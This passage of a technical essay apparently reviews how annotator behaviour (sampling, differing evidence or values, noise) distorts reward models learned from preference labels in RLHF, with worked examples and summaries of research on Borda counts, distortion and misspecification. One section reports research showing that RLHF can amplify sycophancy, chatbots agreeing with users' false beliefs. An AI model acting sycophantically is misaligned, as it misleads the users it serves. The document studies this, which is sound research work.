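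Samplers' error rates also vary with how clear each question is. Suppose they choose the favoured answer 95% of the time on half the items and 60% of the time on the rest. Using their average accuracy of 77.5%, Dawid-Skene would give 77.5% confidence to the winning side of any 3–2 vote. But 3–2 votes come mostly from the harder items, so the favoured answer wins only 61% of such votes. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an alternative, GLAD, which gives each item a difficulty and each annotator a single ability. GLAD would correct much of this error, but it still treats the votes as separate evidence about a true answer.

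Held-hypothesis annotators cause a different mistake. If every item in a batch depends on who is president, 70% of them agree with one another throughout, and the other 30% disagree with that majority on every item. Dawid-Skene would rate the majority as nearly perfect and the minority as nearly always wrong, even though all of them drew from the same posterior. In a batch with many unrelated topics, each person would sometimes be in the minority, and the estimated error rates would even out.

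When annotators differ in values, there may be no true answer to estimate. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason the usual quality checks work poorly for preference labels. An annotator who dislikes being told to check a recent source would appear to make mistakes. Even when annotators agree about what counts as good, quality may be a matter of degree. *AGORA* (2026), which combines ratings from AI judges, shows that Dawid-Skene's classes are then the wrong model, and that Dawid-Skene may remain less accurate than a plain average however many items there are.

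The table compares what a developer can learn from each method when a large pool splits 70/30.

| Annotators | Majority of five | Soft label | Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesians with random errors | The answer they favour, 84% of the time | How often they slip | The favoured answer and each error rate |
| Firm, with separate evidence | A more accurate answer than one person gives | The share whose evidence favours each answer | Accuracy, if it is stable across items |
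| Firm, with different values | The larger camp's choice | The size of each camp | A minority that looks unreliable |
| Fresh samplers | The likelier answer, with an inflated gap | The shared posterior | Too much certainty |
| Held-hypothesis annotators | One answer for a whole topic, if the panel stays the same | The posterior, if enough people vote | False experts on a single topic |
| Remembered cases and a simple rule | The rule's bias, amplified | The rule's output, not the posterior | Shared bias that looks like accuracy |

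In their analysis of anonymous labels, Saravanan and colleagues conclude that a developer can't tell from such labels whether to average a disagreement away, personalise the chatbot or ask annotators more questions.

### What sampling noise can reveal

Sampling by annotators can be an advantage for the person who combines their labels. Suppose every annotator shares the same posterior. If each picks the likelier answer, the pool splits 100/0 whether the posterior is 55% or 99%. If each instead answers by drawing one sample from the posterior, the pool splits 55/45 in the first case and 99/1 in the second, so the soft label reflects how strong their evidence is.

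Researchers in social choice theory, which studies how groups combine preferences, have found the same advantage. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, explain that when people always choose what they prefer, a vote doesn't show how strong the preference is. They recall a simpler model by Caragiannis and Procaccia, in which each person's utilities add up to one and the person votes for an option with probability equal to its utility for them. The expected number of votes for an option then equals its total utility.

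One-sample annotators fit that model exactly when one answer is right, the others are wrong and a right answer is worth 1. Each answer's expected value is then its posterior probability, which is also how often they choose it. This holds even if their posteriors differ. If half the annotators give Ramaphosa 95% and half give him 45%, the pool chooses him 70% of the time, the average of their beliefs. Annotators who always chose the more likely answer would split 50/50. To benefit from this, a developer has to read the share of choices as a probability instead of converting it to a Bradley-Terry gap.

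The argument depends on several conditions:

- Each annotator draws one sample, or a known number. A share of 78.4% means a posterior of 78.4% with one sample and 70% with three.
- Annotators seldom click carelessly. Liu and colleagues model some labels as coin flips, and if 20% are, a 70% posterior produces a share of 66%.
- The draws are independent from one annotator to the next.
- The shared posterior is calibrated, so that answers with a posterior of 70% are right 70% of the time.

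Independence fails if annotators talk to each other or have just seen the same headline. Suppose that half the time, all five annotators on a panel effectively share a single random draw and give the same label. The majority then picks Ramaphosa 77% of the time instead of 84%, and even an unlimited panel would pick him only 85% of the time. The soft labels still average 70% over many panels, but each one is less reliable. If the correlation between annotators is ρ, the average of n labels is as reliable as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, which is about 1.7 for five labels at ρ = 0.5.

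A mistake that the whole pool shares, like the casino crowd's, is worse because more labels won't average it out. If an old article has convinced all the annotators that Zuma is probably still president, the soft label accurately measures their mistaken belief.

A developer could test for calibration by taking questions with known answers and picking out those on which about 70% of a large pool of annotators agree. If the annotators sample their answers from a shared, calibrated posterior, the majority should be right on about 70% of these questions. If they have separate evidence and are each right more often than not, the majority should be right on nearly all of them.

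Small panels also make shares imprecise. Measuring one share to within ten percentage points takes about 80 independent labels, but even MultiPref has only four per comparison. A reward model can partly compensate by pooling similar comparisons, but a share can hide differences before any pooling. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) counts a tie as half a vote for each side, which seems reasonable. A then gets 75% whether the panel gives two votes for A and two ties or three votes for A and one for B, although nobody preferred B in the first case.

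How a developer uses the shares should also depend on why annotators disagree. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* trains several reward functions at once, so that the proportion favouring each response matches the proportion of annotators who do. One proposed use is to pick one of these functions at random for each request and answer according to it. That would fairly represent two groups with different values. But if the annotators all held the same belief about South Africa and gave their labels by sampling from it, this method would tell three in ten users that Zuma is president.

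### Votes on a rare harm

When the stakes are uneven, a group of one-sample voters no longer matches one person with many samples. In the example of the two scripts, A is probably better by 1 but has a 10% chance of being worse by 20. Each one-sample annotator therefore votes for A 90% of the time, although B is better on average. The table compares a majority vote with one person who draws the same number of samples and adds up how much better or worse A is in each.

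| Samples in total | One per voter, majority chooses A | All in one person, who chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 73% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 59% |
| 7 | 99.7% | 48% |

With enough samples, the single person settles on B, while the voters become ever more certain of A. Suppose four of the five samples show the script working and one shows it deleting files. The single person calculates 4 × 1 − 20 = −16 and chooses B. The voters choose A by four votes to one, because the vote of the person who imagined the deletion counts no more than any other.

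Majority labels from five voters give a learned reward gap of 4.75 in favour of A. Soft labels give a gap of 2.2, which doesn't grow with the size of the panel. The true gap is −1.1, so both methods favour the wrong option.

Asking annotators for ratings would help if the scale were wide enough. An average of the true values in each sample would tend towards −1.1. But if annotators use an eight-point scale, with four steps on each side and each step standing for a difference of 1, they can mark the deletion as at most four steps worse. The average is then 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5, and A still wins. The right script would win only if the scale let an annotator count a harm as more than nine times as important as the small gain.

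Sun, Xu and Wei prove in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) that, under a standard model of decision-making, response times can restore information about preference strength that binary labels lose. I doubt response times would help much here, because nine in ten annotators never think of the harm, so it can't affect how long they take.

Discussion is more promising. Kraus and Kroll describe procedures in which annotators talk through each disagreement before they settle on a label. If one of five annotators has thought of the deleted files, the others can take them into account, and the group then acts like one person with five samples. At least one annotator will think of the files 41% of the time in a group of five, and 88% of the time in a group of 20. The discussion has to come before the vote, because a developer can't tell from a minority vote why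 the annotator cast it.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a general account of what happens when a reward model pools choices like these. It defines hidden context as anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the instructions they were following or their own noise. In the paper's model, an annotator with hidden context z chooses the response with the higher utility u(response, z).

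A sampled possibility fits this definition. For the two scripts, z is whether script A deletes the files. The annotator draws z from the posterior and clicks as if it were true, and the reward model isn't given z. The paper's example has the same structure, but with different people instead of different possibilities. Most users of a college-admissions chatbot are well off and slightly prefer not to read about a grant for poor students. A minority needs that information badly, but the chatbot learns to leave it out.

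They prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to such choices, with every pair compared equally often, ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the alternatives:

$$\text{Borda}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \text{ over } b)$$

Here 𝒜 is the set of responses. The name comes from a voting rule. As *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) describes it for three candidates, each voter gives 2 points to their favourite, 1 to their second choice and 0 to their last. A candidate gets one point from a voter for each rival that voter ranks below it, so ranking candidates by total points gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate.

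Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best fit, changing any one reward no longer lowers the loss. For each response a, this requires the average predicted win rate to equal the average actual one:

$$\text{average over } b \text{ of } \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \text{Borda}(a)$$

The left-hand side rises whenever r_a rises, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward. The proof assumes unlimited data and a separate, freely adjustable reward for every response. In a real reward model, responses share parameters, and Halpern and colleagues describe cases in which such a model ranks one response above another that every annotator prefers.

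*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example of an odd Borda winner. Two people rank three colours red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. With two points for each first place and one for each second, red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. Red wins, although three of the five people prefer blue to red. Without green, which is no one's favourite, blue would have won.

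The five people could equally be fresh samplers who share one posterior, which gives 40% probability to a possibility in which red is best and 60% to one in which blue is best. The win rates and the learned ranking would be the same.

Majority labels change the voting rule. Blue wins both of its head-to-head votes by three to two, so a reward model trained on majority labels ranks blue first. Halpern and colleagues identify this as the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win. A decision about how to store labels can therefore change which response the chatbot learns to prefer. (Dong and colleagues cite a result that RLHF does respect pairwise majorities when each pair has only one label. In that case every contest is unanimous, so the two rules agree.)

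#### When the Borda count matches expected utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda ranking agrees with the ranking by expected utility if hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every response. Ordinary errors of judgment may come close to meeting this condition. The scripts don't meet it, because the possibility of deleted files affects only script A.

They also express the Borda count as an average percentile, which is a response's percentile rank among all the alternatives for each possibility z, averaged over the possibilities. If script A already ranks last when it deletes files and the harm is 20, raising the harm to 200 lowers its average utility by 18 but doesn't change its average percentile.

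No algorithm that learns only from comparisons can fully solve this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that for any such method, some hidden context makes the learned ranking differ from the ranking by expected utility, even with unlimited data. They add that giving extreme preferences their full weight is also risky when the context is a person's identity, since a few people with very strong views could then decide the outcome. That concern is weaker when the context is a possibility that a careful annotator would have weighed anyway.

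As a partial remedy, they trained a reward model that outputs a distribution of scores for each response. They tested it on a dataset in which half the labels favored helpfulness and half favored harmlessness, with nothing to indicate which was which. A standard reward model scored the harmful response higher for 25% of the prompts designed to elicit one. Scoring each response by the low end of its distribution cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. A cautious score like this would also suit the scripts if the data revealed the spread. Comparisons between A and B alone would not reveal it, because a 90/10 split fits a rare disaster and a small, steady advantage equally well.

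### Later results on pooled choices

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the Borda result to direct preference optimization and shows that the ranking depends on which responses developers include. In one example, the average reward across two equally common types of user is 4.5 for the first response and 5.0 for the second. Raising the share of a third response in the comparisons from 2% to 4% puts the first response on top, even with unlimited data.

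In another of their examples, one type of user strongly favours long summaries, another strongly favours short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average reward, but they beat each of the others 50.3% of the time, so they rank first. Chatbots produce many near-copies of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues warn that adding these copies to the comparisons can change the learned rewards of other responses.

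Gölz and colleagues measure how much people can lose as a result by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the trained chatbot. They assume that each person follows the Boltzmann formula with the same β and has utilities between 0 and 1. If each person gives one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about β/2, or about 5 at β = 10. The Borda count's distortion is at least about β for large β and at most proportional to β². With the penalty for drifting from the starting chatbot, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in β.

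*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues) traces the exponential growth to a mismatch between the responses people compared and those the starting chatbot tends to write. When the two match, a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards has distortion only proportional to β, which is the best any method can achieve, up to a constant factor. This is reassuring about populations in which people differ but each person responds to their own expected utility. The guarantee is uninformative for one-sample annotators, because once they have drawn a possibility, they choose the better response with certainty, which corresponds to an infinite β.

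Gölz and colleagues find that a different method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the optimal β/2. Without using a reward model, it trains the chatbot to do well in head-to-head comparisons against any rival. But it also uses only win rates, so with two scripts and no penalty for drifting, it would always choose A.

Shirali and colleagues show that a second label from the same annotator allows a first correction for differences between people. Halpern and colleagues go further, reporting that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole mix of types under certain assumptions. These methods work because a person's values stay the same from one comparison to the next. They can also work within a session if an annotator holds the same hypothesis throughout, though they would misclassify that hypothesis as a value. If an annotator instead samples a new possibility for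 each comparison, knowing that the same person made two choices doesn't help to identify what that person had in mind for either. To find that out, a developer would have to ask annotators which possibilities they considered and how bad the worst one would be.

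## How a wrong annotator model distorts the learned reward

Developers seldom ask annotators such questions. They usually fit a Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, whatever their annotators are like. Some of the resulting distortion is harmless. If every learned gap is twice the true one, the ranking of responses stays the same, and doubling the penalty weight λ gives the same chatbot. A reversed gap is harmful because training then makes the worse response more likely. The harm is easier to overlook when the reward model orders every pair correctly but stretches some gaps more than others.

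### Two annotators who share one reward

The pool described earlier mixed erratic annotators (β = 0.5) with steady ones (β = 4). This example uses one of each, who agree completely about how good each response is. Each gives half the labels, and the reward model does not account for who gave which. The table shows how often they choose the better response, and the reward gap that a model with β = 1 learns from the pooled labels if the pairs come from unrelated prompts.

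| True gap | Erratic annotator | Steady annotator | Pool | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56% | 88% | 72% | 0.95 |
| 1 | 62% | 98% | 80% | 1.4 |
| 2 | 73% | over 99.9% | 87% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 82% | over 99.9% | 91% | 2.3 |

Tripling the true gap from 1 to 3 makes the learned gap only 1.6 times as large, whereas it would triple if a single β described this pool. Near a tie, the learned gap grows 2.25 times as fast as the true gap, because 2.25 is the average of the two βs. For large gaps, the steady annotator almost never errs, so only the erratic one's choices still change as the gap grows, and the learned gap grows about half as fast as the true one.

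The learned reward ranks every pair of responses correctly, so a chatbot that always gave the highest-scoring response would do well. But developers also use rewards to compare whole chatbots, and a training step changes many answers at once. Suppose a change raises the true reward of the answers to two prompts by 1 each and lowers that of the answer to a third by 3. The true total is −1, but the reward model's total is 1.4 + 1.4 − 2.3 = 0.5, so the developer adopts a change that makes the chatbot worse.

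Overlapping comparisons limit the distortion. Suppose four responses to one prompt have true rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the pool compares all six pairs equally often. Fitted separately, the neighbouring pairs would give gaps of 1.4 each, or 4.2 in total, but the comparison between the best and the worst would give a gap of only 2.3. The best fit to all six pairs has gaps of 1.05, 0.96 and 1.05. This model predicts the choice rates badly (72% to 74% for neighbours, where the pool's rate is 80%), but its reward gaps are very close to the true gaps of 1. However, many prompts in preference datasets have only one pair of responses, so they have no overlapping comparisons.

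### Which errors leave the ranking intact

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors the Boltzmann formula tolerates. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from a person's actions, such as the route a driver takes. The results apply to preference labels if we treat each prompt as a situation and its two responses as the available actions.

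Skalse and Abate prove that a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality will learn a reward that picks the right action in every situation if the person takes every action occasionally and the best action most often. The guarantee fails if the person takes some other action most often. Ranking whole chatbots correctly also requires the person to follow the Boltzmann formula with the same β in every situation, although the learner may have the wrong value for β. The steady and erratic annotators together choose the better response most often but follow no single β, so a reward learned from their labels picks the right response to each prompt but can still rank chatbots incorrectly.

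For samplers, the outcome depends on the stakes. On right-or-wrong questions, a sampler chooses the likelier answer more often than not, so the learned reward ranks the right response higher. But it can still rank chatbots wrongly. The reward model that learned a gap of 4.6 for a typo and 0.85 for the wrong president would score a chatbot that spells "receive" correctly but names Zuma above one that misspells it but names Ramaphosa. On the two scripts, one-sample annotators choose the worse script 90% of the time, so the learned reward ranks even the two responses in the wrong order.

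The theorems assume that data are unlimited and never contain a pattern of choices that the learner's model rules out, but pairwise comparisons of three or more responses can easily produce such a pattern. In the earlier example with three colours, blue won every head-to-head vote but the Borda count ranked red first.

### Small errors in the model and large errors in the reward

No model of annotators will be exactly right, so we want to know whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging and one encouraging result about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

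The discouraging result is about people who choose from a continuous range, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any set of recorded actions and any assumed model, Hong and colleagues construct a hypothetical person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount. This person's most likely actions are exactly the recorded ones, but their true reward is far from the inferred one. The squared error is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards, so it has no limit if that distance has none.

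The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the recorded angles. Each change is a narrow spike containing almost no probability, so the person's overall behaviour stays very similar to the model's. But the learner scores each reward by how probable it makes the recorded angles, and the spikes change those probabilities. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely in practice.

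This construction doesn't work for a choice between two responses, because two options leave no room for a narrow spike. If annotators choose A 71% of the time instead of 70%, the learned reward gap only grows from 0.85 to 0.90. Small errors matter more near certainty, where going from 99% to 99.9% raises the gap from 4.6 to 6.9.

For the encouraging result, let θ be the true reward parameters and θ̂ the inferred ones. Under two added conditions,

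$$E\left[\|\hat\theta-\theta\|^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\; E\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{person} \,\|\, \text{model})\right]$$

where D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the person's choice probabilities are from the model's. Halving the divergence halves the bound, so better models of people would lead to better rewards. The conditions are that a single reward fits the data best, and that the logarithm of each choice probability is strongly concave in the reward parameters, for both the person and the model. The constant c measures how strongly these curves bend. For a Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 and gaps of at most 3, c is about 0.045, which makes the multiplier 2/c about 44. If gaps can reach 5, it is about 300.

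The pool of two annotators already breaks the concavity condition, which requires each equal increase in the gap to cut the chance of choosing the worse response by at least as large a proportion as the increase before. As the gap rises from 0.5 to 1 to 1.5, the pool's combined chance of choosing the worse response falls from 27.9% to 19.8% to 16.2%. The first increase cuts it by 29% and the second by only 18%, because by then the steady annotator has almost stopped making mistakes. Each annotator satisfies the condition alone, so the bound can hold for every individual but not for the pool.

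One-sample annotators break the conditions in another way. Their choices between the two scripts don't depend on the size of the harm, so no single value for that size fits their choices best. The bound can cover samplers whose uncertainty follows the logistic distribution described earlier, because their choices depend on the average gap.

Hong and colleagues also ran experiments in grid mazes and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, using simulated biases and a bias derived from real people's play. Small errors in the human model did not produce large errors in the reward. This is useful evidence about steering and planning, but the experiments did not ask anyone to compare two pieces of text.

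#### Measuring error by what the reward recommends

Squared distance is a poor measure of harm. If the learned reward gap between two options is 6 instead of 3, the squared error is 9, but the order is unchanged and there may be no damage. Learning a gap of +0.05 instead of −0.05 reverses the order, with a squared error of only 0.01. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, made this criticism and used a distance that is 0 when two rewards rank all ways of behaving identically and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders.

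Skalse and Abate prove that, by this measure, an arbitrarily small departure from the model can lead to a large error if choice probabilities change continuously with the reward, as they do in the Boltzmann formula. This can happen because annotators with opposite preferences choose almost identically when the options are nearly tied. At β = 1, an annotator with a gap of +0.01 chooses A 50.25% of the time, and one with a gap of −0.01 chooses it 49.75% of the time. Half a percentage point of unmodelled behaviour is enough to make the first annotator's choices look like the second's.

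The distance overstates the problem for chatbots because it ignores the overall size of a reward. It counts confusing +0.01 with −0.01 as a complete reversal, but with λ = 1, a reward gap of 0.01 changes the odds of a response by only 1%.

They also show, more worryingly for annotation, that a learner loses the guarantee if it is even slightly wrong about how likely the outcomes are. Suppose an annotator who makes no errors believes that script A has a 4% chance of deleting files, and counts the deletion as 20 times as important as the small gain the script otherwise brings. Choosing A is then correct, because 0.96 × 1 is more than 0.04 × 20. But a learner that assumes the annotator believes the risk is 10% will infer from the same choice that the deletion matters less than nine times as much as the gain. A reward model can therefore be misled by consistently Bayesian annotators who make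 no errors but have different evidence.

### When irrational choices carry more information

Nobody can observe a real person's true reward, so Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people whose rewards and biases they knew. In one set of simulations, each person moved among ten situations with two actions in each, and the learner had to infer which of 64 possible rewards the person had. For seven of the eight kinds of irrationality, there was some strength of the bias at which a learner that knew the bias learned more about the reward than it did from a perfectly rational person.

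One of their examples is a driver behind a slower car. A far-sighted driver does the same thing whether or not they like speed, so we can't infer that preference from the manoeuvre, whereas a short-sighted driver starts to overtake only if they like speed. The same effect occurs with annotators. At a reward gap of 3, the steady annotator chooses the worse response about six times in a million, so we can tell from their labels which response is better but almost nothing about how much better. The erratic annotator chooses the better response 82% of the time, and we can estimate the size of the gap from that rate.

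The gain disappears if the learner has the wrong model. Chan and colleagues found that treating a biased person as Boltzmann-rational could be worse than ignoring the person's behaviour and keeping the prior. In a simple case based on the two scripts, a learner starts with even odds between "A is better by 1.1" and "B is better by 1.1", and nine of ten one-sample annotators choose A. Each click for A multiplies the odds in favour of A by e^1.1, or about 3, and the one click for B cancels one of the nine. The learner ends up with odds of about 6,600 to 1 in favour of the wrong reward.

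In the simulations, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. None of the eight biases was sampling, but a roughly correct model can also help when annotators sample. Suppose a learner knows that the harm is 20 and wrongly thinks that each annotator takes a majority vote of three samples. It will infer a posterior of about 80% from the 90% choice rate and estimate A's average advantage as 0.80 × 1 − 0.20 × 20, or about −3. The true figure is −1.1, so the learner gets the size wrong but picks the right script.

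Wrong assumptions about which options a person considered can be as damaging as wrong assumptions about how they chose. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheap packet. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they prefer to pay more for fewer peanuts. In the worst of their simulations, the robot moved towards the opposite of the true reward. Other errors cancelled out on average, for instance when the robot was as likely to assume too many options as too few and the person would have chosen the same option either way. An annotator always has both responses on the screen, but one who skips the end of a response judges a shorter text than the reward model scores.

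The more recent *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers a person who is still finding out what they like. It proves that if we know only that the person's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, we can learn which option is best from their choices, but not the size of the rewards. If someone ends up always choosing A, we can't tell whether A is better by 1 or by 10. If the person instead follows the Boltzmann formula with a known β, and their estimates approach the true reward quickly enough, we can recover the reward from how often they choose each option. One-sample annotators satisfy neither assumption on the two scripts, because without feedback they choose A as often in the thousandth comparison as in the first.

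### Preferences that no single reward can fit

The annotator described earlier, who imagines one of three kinds of user for each comparison, prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. Dong and colleagues use the same rates to show that sometimes no reward fits. To predict a rate of two-thirds, the preferred response must score ln 2, or about 0.69, higher than the other. The three differences would then add up to 2.08, but A − B, B − C and C − A add up to zero for any three scores. The best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

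The learned reward can be correct even when the model fits badly. If the three kinds of user gain and lose by the same amounts, the responses are equally good on average, so equal scores are correct. However, the reward model loses the information that the best response depends on who is asking.

Dong and colleagues split a reward model's avoidable loss into one part from responses that the model cannot tell apart and another from preferences that no set of scores can reconcile. Suppose a model uses so few features that A and C look identical. It has to predict 50% for that pair, although the true rate for C is 67%, and the circle is hidden. Adding a feature that separates A and C reveals the circle, but the best prediction is still 50%, so the total loss stays the same and only its cause changes. In experiments on three real preference datasets, the total was often lowest for a moderate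 number of features, so a more detailed reward model is not always better. Because the argument uses only the pooled choice rates, it also applies to samplers, although Dong and colleagues assume that each annotator has fixed utilities plus random noise.

#### An average with the wrong sign

A Bradley-Terry model can mislead a developer even about which of two kinds of response annotators favour. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study chatbots that agree with a user's false belief. They prove that under weak training pressure, agreement becomes more common if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones.

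They then construct a case with two agreeing and two correcting responses. Averaged over the pairs with one of each, the log-odds of the annotators' choices favour agreement by 0.316. But the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model scores the agreeing responses 0.066 lower on average than the correcting ones. Someone auditing the labels by their log-odds would expect training to make the chatbot more sycophantic, but weak training would make it slightly less so.

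It is debatable which sign is wrong. The agreeing responses win only 48% of the mixed comparisons, but the average log-odds are positive because one agreeing response beats one correcting response 98% of the time, which gives that single pair log-odds of 3.9.

One-sample annotators could not produce this example. Three of its choice rates form a cycle, with the first response chosen over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. These rates are 98%, 94% and 64%, or about 257% in total. A one-sample annotator ranks the responses under a single possibility, and a ranking can agree with at most two of the three choices in a cycle, so the rates can add up to at most 200%. The same limit applies to a pool of firm annotators who disagree. Annotators who count wins over several samples can exceed it. For example, taking the majority of three samples raises three rates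 of 67% to 74% each, or 222% in total.

Shapira and colleagues also prove when the average reward gap has the same sign as the average log-odds. If a Bradley-Terry model fits the choices exactly, the two are equal. If it doesn't, the signs are guaranteed to match if the average log-odds exceed the average misfit divided by δ(1 − δ), where all the true and predicted choice rates lie between δ and 1 − δ. With rates between 10% and 90% and an average misfit of five percentage points, average log-odds above 0.56 are enough.

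This guarantee applies to how well the reward matches what annotators chose, not what they want. A Bradley-Terry model can fit a 90/10 split between the two scripts perfectly and still give a higher reward to the script that is worse on average. A developer therefore can't detect this kind of error by checking how well the reward model predicts new labels.

Reward errors carry over into behaviour. Shapira and colleagues took prompts that contained a user's mistake, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of the prompts. When another chatbot wrote several answers to each prompt and the one with the highest reward score was selected, sycophancy rose with the number of answers on these prompts and fell on the rest. The agreeing and correcting responses were generated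 with different instructions, so differences in writing style may explain part of the gap in scores.

### Repairs that change β

The simplest fix, giving each annotator their own β, works perfectly for the steady and erratic annotators. When each label is linked to its annotator, the reward model can use the erratic annotator's log-odds, which are 0.5 at the smaller gap and 1.5 at the larger one, a ratio of exactly three. The developer has to keep annotator identities and collect many labels from each person. Measuring log-odds of 0.5 to within 0.1 takes about 1,600 labels at that gap, although a reward model can pool comparisons with gaps of different sizes.

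Fitting a personal β to each annotator assumes that all annotators share one reward and that each is equally reliable on every item. If 30% of a pool dislikes being told to check a recent source, these people will seem to choose the worse response on purpose, and their best-fitting β will be negative. If the developer allows only positive values, their β will be pushed to zero, which in effect deletes their labels. For samplers, a personal β can capture how long each one deliberates, but not why the same person is nearly certain on an item about a typo and torn on an item about a president.

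Liu, Shi and Sun describe methods that let β depend on the type of prompt or on the annotator's background, so a model could treat an annotator as reliable on recipes and unreliable on tax law. It could also correct for samplers who are more uncertain about long technical responses than about short ones. But if every type of prompt has its own β and its own rewards, the labels again determine only the product of β and reward. The developer needs a link between the types, such as comparisons that trade accuracy against style, or some items whose reward gap is known. As before, no positive β can put the two scripts in the right order.

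Other methods in the survey give each person or group a separate reward. These suit annotators with lasting differences in values, but they need either many labels per person or background information that predicts those values. Liu, Shi and Sun note that statisticians must first decide whether to estimate an average reward, one for each group or one for each person, and determine whether sparse and conflicting labels can identify it.

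#### Lowering β where bias is likely

Horter and colleagues set a separate β for every label. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the annotator's choice reflects a known cognitive bias, such as anchoring on the first number mentioned. The new value is

$$\beta = \sigma\big(k\,(t - D)\big)$$

where t is a threshold and k sets how abruptly β falls around it. The researchers tune both on held-out examples.

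Suppose k = 10 and t = 0.5, and three of four annotators choose a biased answer. With β = 1 for everyone, the best-fitting reward puts the biased answer ahead by ln 3, or about 1.1. If the judge gives the three biased labels D = 0.8 and the other label D = 0.2, β becomes 0.05 for the three annotators and 0.95 for the fourth. The best-fitting reward then puts the unbiased answer ahead by 2.6, although only one annotator chose it.

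Horter and colleagues trained a chatbot on a large set of bias problems in which three out of four simulated labels favoured the biased answer. It gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the original model and about 1.7% for chatbots trained with a fixed β. The improvement depended largely on the judge's accuracy. The rate of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four types where its accuracy was below 55%.

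In this method, β depends on which answer the annotator picked, so it is not really a model of how annotators choose. At the fitted gap of 2.6, the formula gives a 47% chance of choosing the biased answer and a 92% chance of choosing the other, which add up to 139%. In practice, the judge determines which labels count. This assumes that annotators have a true preference that the bias hides, and that the judge can recognise the relevant biases well. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples per type to correct the judge on the larger dataset. They did not test the method on biased labels from real annotators.

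The method could correct the comparison between the two scripts. If a judge assigned D = 0.8 to every click for A and 0.2 to every click for B, B's learned reward would exceed A's by 1.3, close to the true difference of 1.1. But sampling is not on any list of cognitive biases, so the judge would have to notice the danger to the user's files. A developer whose judge can do this has little need for annotators in that comparison.

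### Scoring with a distribution

A reward model can also learn a range of scores for each response, as in the distributional method of Siththaranjan and colleagues. This fix seems well suited to one-sample annotators, whose choices reflect a different possible value each time. But it assumes that choices vary because the responses have several possible values. If they vary because an annotator is erratic, the learned scores will show that person's noise as risk in the response.

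The main obstacle is data, since comparing A with B alone doesn't reveal the range, though comparing A with a series of deliberately bad scripts could. Suppose script B has a value of zero and the developer can make scripts with known values of −5, −15 and −25. One-sample annotators will choose A over each of the first two 90% of the time. They will always choose A over the third, because even deleting the user's files is a loss of only 20. From the jump between 90% and 100%, the developer can infer that A has a 10% chance of a loss between 15 and 25, and a finer series would narrow that range. Comparing A with scripts slightly better than B would identify the gain of 1 in the same way.

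About 30 labels for each alternative would be enough to distinguish 90% from 100%, because a 90% rate produces 30 choices of A in a row only 4% of the time. This doesn't contradict the proof that comparisons alone can't always recover expected utility, because here the developer also supplies the values of the alternatives. Supplying them is difficult because the series has to extend beyond the worst harm A could cause, and someone has to know how bad each alternative is. The rates would also depend on how many samples annotators draw and whether they think of extreme outcomes more often than those outcomes occur, so the developer would still need to find out how annotators sample.
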